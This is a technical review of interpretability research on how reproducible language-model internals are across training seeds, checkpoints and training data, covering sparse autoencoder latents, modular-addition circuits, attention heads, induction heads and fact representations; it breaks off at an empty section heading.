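In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the dictionary vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

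Only 42% of the 32,768 latents passed, and 30% did for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were legible. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 on an automatic test. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and was active on characters inside longer words. Latents that more SAEs shared had higher interpretability scores on average, but a latent with a good explanation may still be missing from another SAE.

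A comparison of two SAEs can't show whether every latent is somewhat unreliable or whether some always return and others never do. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. The reappearance probability of a latent with dictionary vector $e_i$ is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a similar vector:

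$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\,\#\{k : \max_j \cos(e_i, e_j^{(k)}) \ge 0.7\}$$

The mean was about 0.75. In a comparison of several SAE types, 52% of the latents in SAEs of this kind were stable, meaning they returned in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%. The other 38% fell in between, so the latents don't divide neatly into real and accidental ones.

The mean reappearance probability, 0.75, is also the average share of one SAE's latents that another contains. Paulo and Belrose's shares were lower, at 42% and 30%, but they required both the encoder and dictionary vectors to match, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared only dictionary vectors. The two studies also examined different models and different parts of the network. Gerasimov's team found that requiring one-to-one pairs made almost no difference.

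The percentages also depend on the threshold. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, far closer than two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would be. But when two vectors just pass, the component they share accounts for only about half of each one's squared length. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of stable latents fell and the share of unstable ones rose for every type of SAE, but the order of the types didn't change. Comparisons made under the same rule are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

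Checking whether features reappear across runs also helps distinguish trained from untrained networks, which automatic interpretability scores often fail to do. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds, but many explanations still scored well.

### What the unstable latents are

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. It also did much more damage to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the model's activations. The comparison used more unstable latents because they were active less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

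The two groups also differ in what they respond to. Typical explanations of unstable latents were "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words" and "words ending in the substring '-el'", while stable latents typically responded to reflexive pronouns or to "no longer" and similar phrases. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Using only the explanations, GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy (chance is 50%). The latents that return therefore seem more often to track content, although many respond to a single word.

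Two SAEs can disagree about every latent and still agree about the space that the latents cover. Suppose one SAE uses the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another uses

$$\left(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13\right), \quad \left(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23\right), \quad \left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right)$$

Both sets consist of perpendicular unit vectors that span all three dimensions. But no cosine between the sets is above 0.67, so none of the three latents reappears at a threshold of 0.7, while all three do at 0.65.

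Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The directions that best summarised the unstable latents of one SAE accounted for those of other SAEs almost as well. This is limited evidence, because the unstable latents effectively fill 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and two spaces that large would overlap heavily by chance. More convincingly, a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their dictionary vectors in one SAE did nearly as well on another, so the unstable latents of different runs lie in the same region.

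To test whether crowding could make latents unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding is therefore enough to make latents unstable, but the researchers don't claim it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

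### Dictionary size, training data and weight penalties

In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, SAEs had a smaller share of latents in common across runs when they had larger dictionaries or used more latents at a time. Longer training increased the overlap. Gerasimov's team found no consistent effect of dictionary size. Enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. In their main setting, more training did not eliminate unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

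The number of shared latents can rise even as the percentage falls. If a dictionary of 16,000 latents shares 60% of them with its rerun and one of 64,000 shares 30%, the number of shared latents has doubled. Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features implies that small SAEs should recover the most common features and larger ones should add rarer features to the same list. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. Paulo and Belrose's data are consistent with this, since the most frequently active latents tended to be the ones that all nine SAEs shared, though there were many exceptions.

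The type of SAE makes a large difference, as these results for layer 7 of GPT-2 show:

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |

Stability alone is a poor basis for choosing an SAE, because a training method with a consistent bias can lead every run to the same wrong answer. The sparsity penalty, for example, pushes runs from every seed towards feature absorption. When Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from equally common features, TopK SAEs recovered nearly all the features and JumpReLU SAEs recovered almost none.

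How much text an SAE needs also depends on the goal. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference early. The latents took longer, as these figures for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B show:

| Activations used | Encoder and dictionary vectors point to the same partner | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
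|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The first column of percentages probably overstates the agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. In one of those two pairs, the latents had an average cosine below 0.2 and different explanations. The study therefore shows how more data changes an SAE, but it can't show how far SAEs with different seeds would agree.

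Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalised large weights to try to make SAEs trained from different seeds more alike. On TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of latents in common rose from under 2% to about 35%. That share counts only live latents, and the penalty left about 90% of latents dead. In the SAE they used for further tests, about 1,700 of 16,384 latents stayed live. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller proportional increase than the rise in the share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly works by finding a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

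The surviving latents were somewhat better for steering, which means adding a latent's vector to the activations while the model writes. A language model judged that steering moved the text towards the latent's described meaning in 13% of cases, compared with 6% without the penalty.

Another remedy is to pool many runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often across runs, then trained them briefly. These SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. But some latents became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that directions particular to one run can still help with reconstruction.

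### Modular addition: the same method with different numbers

Retraining the model itself makes comparison harder, because two networks can behave identically while using different coordinates. For a few small tasks, researchers can avoid this problem by working out the whole algorithm each network uses and comparing the algorithms.

The best-studied task is modular addition, which works like a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12, using 30% of the possible pairs. The networks first memorised those pairs and only much later learned to add the others correctly.

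The networks had learned to place the numbers on circles and add angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 sits at 300 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. The attention and MLP parts combine them with the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

$$\cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 \times 0 - (-0.87) \times 1 = 0.87$$
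$$\sin(300° + 90°) = -0.87 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$$

The angle with this cosine and sine is 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. The output matrix then scores each possible answer $c$ by the cosine of the angle between $c$ and this position. The answer 1 scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score nearly as high, at 0.87.

A second circle fixes this. If each step covers 150 degrees instead of 30, the right answer again scores 1, while 0 and 2 score −0.87. Added together, the two circles give 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. The number of times a circle goes round as one counts through all the numbers is its frequency $k$, and with $p$ numbers the total score is

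$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each circle. In the main network, a sum of this form with five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the scores.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four other seeds. All five networks used the same method, but with different circles:

| Run | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
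| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No two runs share more than one frequency. In each of the four extra runs, removing the frequencies in the table made the network perform worse than guessing, and removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Someone who had studied only the main network and looked for frequency 14 in the others would have wrongly concluded that they worked differently.

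No frequency suits the task better than any other. Because 113 is prime, multiplying all the numbers by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other and leaves every sum correct. Which frequencies a network learns must therefore depend on chance, as the choice among identical features does in the toy model of superposition.

When the options differ, networks learn some more often than others, though chance still plays a part. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine operations from several mathematical groups, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. They argue that the networks turn each operation into a matrix and multiply the matrices, and that rotation on a circle is a special case of this. Each group has a known, complete list of basic matrix systems. Across 50 random seeds on the reordering task, most networks used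 two systems, typically the same simple pair. Others used different systems or more of them, and none used the six-dimensional one.

Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that training runs learn solutions from the same family but vary in which ones they learn. Their results contradict strong universality, the hypothesis that the same features form every time.

### When two methods count as one

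Networks sometimes differ in more than the frequencies they use. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were fixed. The standard network added angles as described above, while the other averaged the two points on the circle. For 10 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15 degrees, half the correct angle of 30 degrees. The MLP then doubles the angle.

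The average of two points on opposite sides of the circle is close to the centre, where the angle is hard to read. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, this multiplies each circle's score by

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k (a-b)}{p}\right)\right|$$

On the 12-hour clock, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both give 1, but the averaging formula's factor is 0.97 for the first sum and 0.26 for the second. Adding angles directly would treat the two sums alike, so the methods predict different patterns of confidence. When one circle was isolated in the network with fixed attention, the averaging formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs and the angle-adding formula explained 75%.

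Zhong and colleagues mainly compare two architectures, which provides little evidence about the effect of seeds. But they also report that small changes in the starting weights or training settings can lead to a different method, and that some networks use several methods at once. They established the doubling step by listing the MLP's output for every input, but did not explain how the MLP carries it out.

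McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number is below 91. If it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it is 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it is 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. The networks use ranges instead of exact lists. Each neuron is active when the answer falls in a certain arc of its circle, and only the right answer lies in the active arcs of all the circles.

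This description is specific enough to be tested. It predicts that networks with trained embeddings need a number of frequencies that grows only with the logarithm of $p$, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this in both kinds of transformer and in plain MLPs. The findings are less settled for the wider family of tasks. McCracken's team reports that Stander and colleagues trained networks on reordering tasks under the same conditions as Chughtai's team but found a different mechanism, based on sets of related operations instead of matrix products.

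A poor choice of coordinates can also make networks that use the same method appear to use different ones. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, unlike those that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the multiplying networks turn multiplication into addition by writing each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With the numbers arranged around the circle by exponent, these networks use only a few frequencies, as in addition. The first linear probes on Othello failed for a similar reason.

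### Neurons and attention heads in language models

Nobody can write out the full algorithm of a language model, so researchers compare individual parts across training runs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues took GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds, recorded their neurons' activity on the same 100 million tokens, and looked for neurons in different models whose activity rose and fell together. This method can match neurons at different positions in each model because it compares only their activity.

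Only 1% to 5% of neurons had consistent counterparts across models, depending on the correlation threshold. These universal neurons usually had clear meanings and fell into a few families. The models could still have many features in common, since each could mix the same features differently across its neurons.

Researchers can compare attention heads more directly, since a head's attention weights for a given text always refer to the same tokens. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models with 2 to 12 layers. They repeated each one 50 times with new seeds, except the 12-layer GPT-2 small models, which they trained five times each. For every head in one run, they searched the same layer of another run for the head with the most similar attention weights, measured by cosine similarity and averaged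 over a set of prompts. A head's stability is the average similarity of its best matches across all the other runs.

The middle layers were the least stable. In an eight-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. The dip was larger in deeper models. When heads could be matched across layers, most still matched best with a head at the same depth, but middle-layer heads more often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

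How close a match these scores indicate depends on the length of the prompt. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, and another always attends to the first token. They do quite different things, yet on a five-token prompt the cosine between their attention weights is 0.68, because both have to put all their weight on the few tokens available. With 50 tokens it falls to 0.30. This may be part of the reason Bali and colleagues measured lower stability on longer prompts. It also means that a score of 0.70 could indicate a fair match or almost none, depending on the prompts.

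Redundancy also makes heads in the early and late layers easier to match across runs. These heads resemble one another within a single model, so almost any of them will have a close match in another run, while heads in the middle layers are more distinct. Unstable heads can still be important. When heads were removed one at a time, the unstable ones tended to matter more in later layers, though the correlations were small and noisy. Unstable SAE latents, by contrast, contributed little.

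Part of the variation comes from the training recipe. When the team switched from the optimiser Adam to AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, heads became clearly more stable in the deeper models and in all the models without MLPs. Predictions were about as good as before. A developer could therefore get more reproducible heads by changing the optimiser, although the largest models in this study had only 124 million weights.

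The residual stream varied less than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues compared residual streams using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely two models agree on which inputs are similar and is unaffected by rotations. This score isn't on the same scale as the cosine used for heads, so the size of the difference between them has no clear meaning. Subtracting the agreement between two untrained networks would give a better estimate of what training reproduces.

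Training runs look more alike when they are described more coarsely. Attention heads match better across runs than single neurons do, and the residual stream matches better still. Likewise, runs share a general method of addition more often than they share particular frequencies. Some of this increase follows from the coarser description alone. Two dictionaries that each span all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 must cover the same space, and any two networks that add correctly have addition in common. The evidence for recurrence is strongest where a coarse description could have been wrong, as with the slow growth in the number of frequencies, or where fine units return far more often than they do in an untrained network, as about half of the SAE latents in GPT-2 do. The GPT-2 result comes from a single set of weights, so it shows that different SAEs find many of the same directions in one trained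 model, but not that a retrained GPT-2 would contain them.

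## How the structure depends on training time and training text

Training runs that differ only in their random seed use the same text and number of steps, so a feature that appears in every run may still depend on either. To test this, researchers compare checkpoints from a single run or train models on text they have altered.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Training a separate SAE for each checkpoint makes comparison hard, because two SAEs often learn different latents even from identical activations. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It takes the activation $x_c$ that each checkpoint $c$ computes for the same token and combines them into a single list of latent activities $f$:

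$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_e^c x_c + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_d^c f + b_d^c$$

A latent therefore has one activity for all the checkpoints but a separate dictionary vector for each. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and penalises each latent's activity multiplied by the length of its vector:

$$\sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i\, \lVert W_{d,i}^c \rVert$$

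If a latent doesn't help reconstruct an early checkpoint's activations, the penalty shrinks the latent's vector for that checkpoint towards zero. A latent for plural nouns might have a vector of length 0.05 early in training and 0.95 at the end, which would show that the feature formed in between. A latent's vectors can also point in different directions at different checkpoints, so a crosscoder can track a feature whose direction changes during training.

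But a crosscoder can't show a latent changing its meaning, because the latent's activity is the same for every checkpoint. If a model's detector for "woman" gradually broadened to cover all nouns for people, the crosscoder would have to represent this as one latent fading while another grew.

### From word fragments to grammatical classes

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Pythia-1B. They chose checkpoints around the points where the model's activations, or its accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects, changed most. This accuracy was about 50%, close to chance, after 128 million tokens of training. It exceeded 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed about level until training ended at 286 billion.

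For each latent, they estimated how much setting it to zero would help the wrong verb form against the right one. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total over three checkpoints. These are some of the latents that mattered for the task:

| What activates the latent | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
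| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model seems to have relied largely on particular words and endings early in training, and on grammatical classes later. Some of the latents that mattered at the end of training had contributed little at 4 billion tokens, although accuracy hardly changed between those two points. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in Pythia-160M. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", three different latents were the main contributor at different points in training.

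The trend towards grammatical classes depends partly on human judgment, since people wrote the descriptions of the latents. Bayazit and colleagues also found early checkpoints harder to interpret, and a latent that nobody can describe can't be counted as a grammatical class. Ge and colleagues tested the trend by having Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen latents that had formed during training, from 1, for a single word or token, to 5. Latents that peaked later were more complex on average, but the correlation was only 0.31, so timing accounts for about a tenth of the variance in complexity.

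Bayazit and colleagues also studied BLOOM-1B, a model trained on many languages. At 6 billion tokens, one latent detected the main verb of a clause only in English, while most of the latents that worked across languages responded to punctuation. At later checkpoints, others responded to meaning or grammar across languages, including one for words meaning "boss". The team describes this as single-language features merging into shared ones. Their counts only partly fit that description. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap between each language's ten most important latents fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, and rose clearly only by 341 billion. Most of the latents Hindi shared with the other languages still responded to punctuation and parentheses. This may be because Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, or because Hindi uses a different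 script.

### A turning point near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues tracked training in finer detail, using crosscoders that covered 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Most latents followed one of two courses. Some were present in the random starting weights, like those that SAEs find in untrained networks, and mostly faded during training. The others began to form around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens, during the period when Pythia-1B learned agreement.

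Most of the new latents were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later, so these latents must have lasted for nearly all the rest of training. Their directions rotated slowly but still resembled the original ones at the end.

The directions before and after step 1,000 were almost perpendicular, which Ge and colleagues describe as a universal turning point. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a latent that forms at step 1,000 has a vector close to zero before then, and the direction of such a short vector means little. The later rotation is better evidence, because by then the feature is present at both steps being compared.

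The model's predictions improve fastest before most of these latents exist. Ge and colleagues found that it first learns how common each token is and which token tends to follow which. During this period, its loss comes close to the lowest possible with those statistics alone. A transformer with no layers can also learn these statistics, so a model can improve its predictions a lot without much internal structure.

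*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found that many different language models rely on simple statistics early in training. The study analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. A word's frequency, its probability given the few words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' word-level behaviour. The models went through the same phases whether they learned from OpenWebText or the Pile, two large collections of mostly English text, and whether or not they were transformers. The order of learning therefore probably depends more on the regularities of text and the goal of predicting it than on the transformer architecture. But the study measured only the models' behaviour, not their internal features.

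### Induction heads

Some structure appears abruptly during training. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. Suppose the text is "Mrs Dursley was thin. Mrs", with each word as one token. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at "Dursley" contains the information that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Dursley" and raise its score as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never occurred together in training.

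*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, in models of many sizes. During the same period, the models became much better at using a long context. Before then, the probability they gave the correct token was at most about 1.2 times as high at the 500th position of a text as at the 50th. Afterwards, the ratio stayed at about 1.5. One-layer models never made this jump, as expected if an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

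Individual predictions changed accordingly. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model got better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because it now predicted "Dursley" again.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the team changed the architecture so that a single head could look up a token by the one before it. One-layer models then learned to use long contexts too, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than before. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit of a long context. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same time, and the team had only about 15 checkpoints to date them.

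A later study, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), reproduced the sudden change in a controlled task and found that the model first used a different method, in which the first layer's heads contributed directly to its predictions. By the end of training, cutting those heads' direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, because the induction heads in the second layer had taken over.

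Ge and colleagues found that latents in Pythia-6.9B that respond to the preceding token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Those that respond to a repeated token and help predict what followed it appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, after at least 20 billion tokens. This is much later than the induction heads appeared in Olsson and colleagues' models, but the models differ, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. The general copying mechanism may also form first, and the model may develop more specialised features for repetition later.

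### Why repetition in the text matters

An induction head helps only if the text repeats itself. Olsson and colleagues saw the same abrupt change when they trained some small models on a different dataset, but this doesn't show whether the change depends on repetition, because ordinary text of any kind is full of it. For example, a rare name that occurs once in a chapter is likely to occur again soon.

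Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, varied this property on purpose. They trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and had them label one last character. In "bursty" sequences, that character had already appeared three times, so the model could either find its label in the sequence or memorize it. They then tested the models on unfamiliar characters with new labels, which the models could find only in the sequence.

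The models learned to use the sequence only if the training data were bursty and contained many rare characters. When there were few kinds of character, they memorised the labels instead. No model learned both skills well when every kind was equally common, but both skills appeared together when the frequencies roughly followed the pattern in natural languages, with a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones. In some runs, the ability to use the sequence later faded as the model memorised more labels, so a skill that emerges during training may not be permanent.

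The team changed only the data, so these comparisons show that the data caused the difference. Recurrent networks trained on the same data didn't learn to use the sequence, so the architecture was necessary too. The experiments used images and measured only behaviour, so they don't show whether the successful models had induction heads like those in language models.

Induction heads also seem to form later when the training sequences are longer. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a minimal task in a modified transformer and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long.

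### Facts and how often they occur

Individual facts vary much more in frequency than repetition does. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined whether this affects how models represent them. They used 24 relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals, and tested whether a single linear map could replace much of the model's computation for each relation:

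$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the activation at the subject, such as "Miles Davis", in a middle layer, and $o$ is the final activation from which the model predicts the object, "trumpet". The same $W$ and $b$, estimated from eight examples, must work for every musician. This is a different sense of "linear" from each property having its own direction. To test the map, the researchers used it to edit the activation at "Miles Davis" to try to make the model answer "guitar" instead, and recorded how often such edits succeeded.

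They then counted how often each subject and object occurred together in the training text. They could do this for each of eight checkpoints of the OLMo models because the developers have published the training data in order. The average count for a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with its editing score. The correlation was lower for counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

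Relations usually scored above 0.9 once their pairs had occurred together often enough on average:

| Model | Average number of co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J, with 6 billion weights | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

Common relations passed the threshold early and already scored high at the first checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens. The number of exposures therefore seems to matter more than the stage of training. The thresholds are averages for whole relations, so a model may not represent a particular fact linearly after its thousandth occurrence.

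A model can also recall facts without a good linear map. Given a few examples in its prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training text. For foods and their countries of origin, the map developed before accurate recall. At one stage of training, 65% of the edits worked, while the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly.

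The link was strong enough that a regression fitted to OLMo could estimate how often objects occurred in GPT-J's training text. Its estimates were within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% when it used the model's output probabilities. Individual estimates could still be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in that text, but the regression estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

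These findings are correlational, since the researchers didn't change the training text. Common relations may also be simpler. A fact that occurs thousands of times usually occurs in many different sentences, so we can't tell from the counts whether repetition or variety matters.

### The same facts in different words

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) separated the effects of training time and training text by using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. In the basic version of the text, each person had one six-sentence biography, with the sentences always in the same order. In another version, each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences.

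A model was trained on biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested on the other half. It answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly when the training text had one biography per person, and 96.6% when it had five varied biographies per person. The architecture, training settings and facts were the same, so the difference must come from how the text presented the facts. More repetition didn't help. A larger model trained on each single biography 1,350 times could recite the biographies almost perfectly but still failed on the questions.

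Probes showed where the model stored the facts. In the basic version, a probe on the last layer predicted a person's employer correctly about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model seems to have learned to predict the employer from preceding details such as the birth date and university, rather than from the person's name. With varied biographies, probes could read all six facts almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

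The probes weren't strictly linear, because they could slightly adjust the model's embeddings. This is less of a concern since the same kind of probe failed on the model trained on single biographies.

Using five differently worded biographies, with their sentences in a fixed order, raised accuracy on the questions from 9.7% to 41%. Shuffling the sentences in five ways instead of one, without rewording them, raised it from 4.4% to 70%.

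How a model represents facts about one person can even depend on text about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and left everyone else's single biography unchanged. Accuracy on the others rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and probes showed that the model now linked more of their details directly to their names. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't help. The model apparently learned from the celebrities to attach such details to a name, then did the same for people with only one biography. The structure therefore came from the training text as a whole, and one couldn't have predicted it from the sentences about a given person alone.

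### Removing word order

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence. In milder versions, they kept some groups of two to four neighbouring words together. As a baseline, they built a corpus of words drawn at random according to their frequency, which also removed any information about which words occur in the same sentence.

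Two tests measured the models' knowledge of grammar. In the first, a trained nonlinear probe had to identify the word that each word in a normal sentence depends on. In the second, which used no probe, the models had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a hidden verb. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training text | Dependencies found by a trained probe | Correct verb form, no probe |
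|---|---|---|
| Natural | 80.4% | 91.2% |
| Shuffled, groups of up to four words kept | 78.0% | 66.9% |
| Shuffled, pairs kept | 78.2% | 61.3% |
| Shuffled word by word | 69.3% | 59.0% |
| Words drawn by frequency | 74.2% | 65.4% |

The verb test clearly distinguished models trained on natural text from models trained on text with shuffled pairs, but the probe hardly did. The probe scored 74.2% even on the model trained without any real sentences, so it must have learned much of the task from its own training examples. Its 80.4% on the normal model is therefore weak evidence that training on natural text produced a representation of syntax. The verb test avoids this problem.

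Other probes tested which properties a model needs word order to learn. Probes for tense were about 88% accurate whether the model was trained on natural or shuffled text, presumably because English verbs often show tense in their form. Accuracy at detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped fell from 82% with natural text to 58% with shuffled text.

Shuffling also left more order in the text than it seemed to. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, pointed out that Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. The fragments of a long word therefore stayed together in the right order, so the models learned to attend to neighbouring positions. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance. A linear probe identified which of two words came first in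 a normal sentence with 72% accuracy on the shuffled model, compared with 80% on the normal one and 50% on a model with no information about position.

The remaining order was mostly local. When Ravishankar and colleagues sorted dependencies by distance, the shuffled model came closest to the normal one on links between neighbouring words. It did clearly worse than the normal model on tasks that depend on who did what to whom. On WinoGrande, where a model must work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to, it scored 55.7%, compared with 62.9% for the normal model and 50% for guessing.

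## How the findings change with model size

Most experiments on internal structure use models with at most a few billion weights, and the best-understood networks are far smaller. Few studies measure the same thing in the same way across sizes, so it is hard to know how many of the findings hold for larger models.

Model size had mixed effects in two earlier results. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes located places only slightly better in the 70-billion-weight Llama-2 model than in the 7-billion-weight one. Size seemed to matter more for rare facts, since Merullo and colleagues' linear maps worked well in OLMo-7B for relations whose pairs occurred together in the training data less than half as often as was necessary in OLMo-1B.

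### Legible latents in a commercial model

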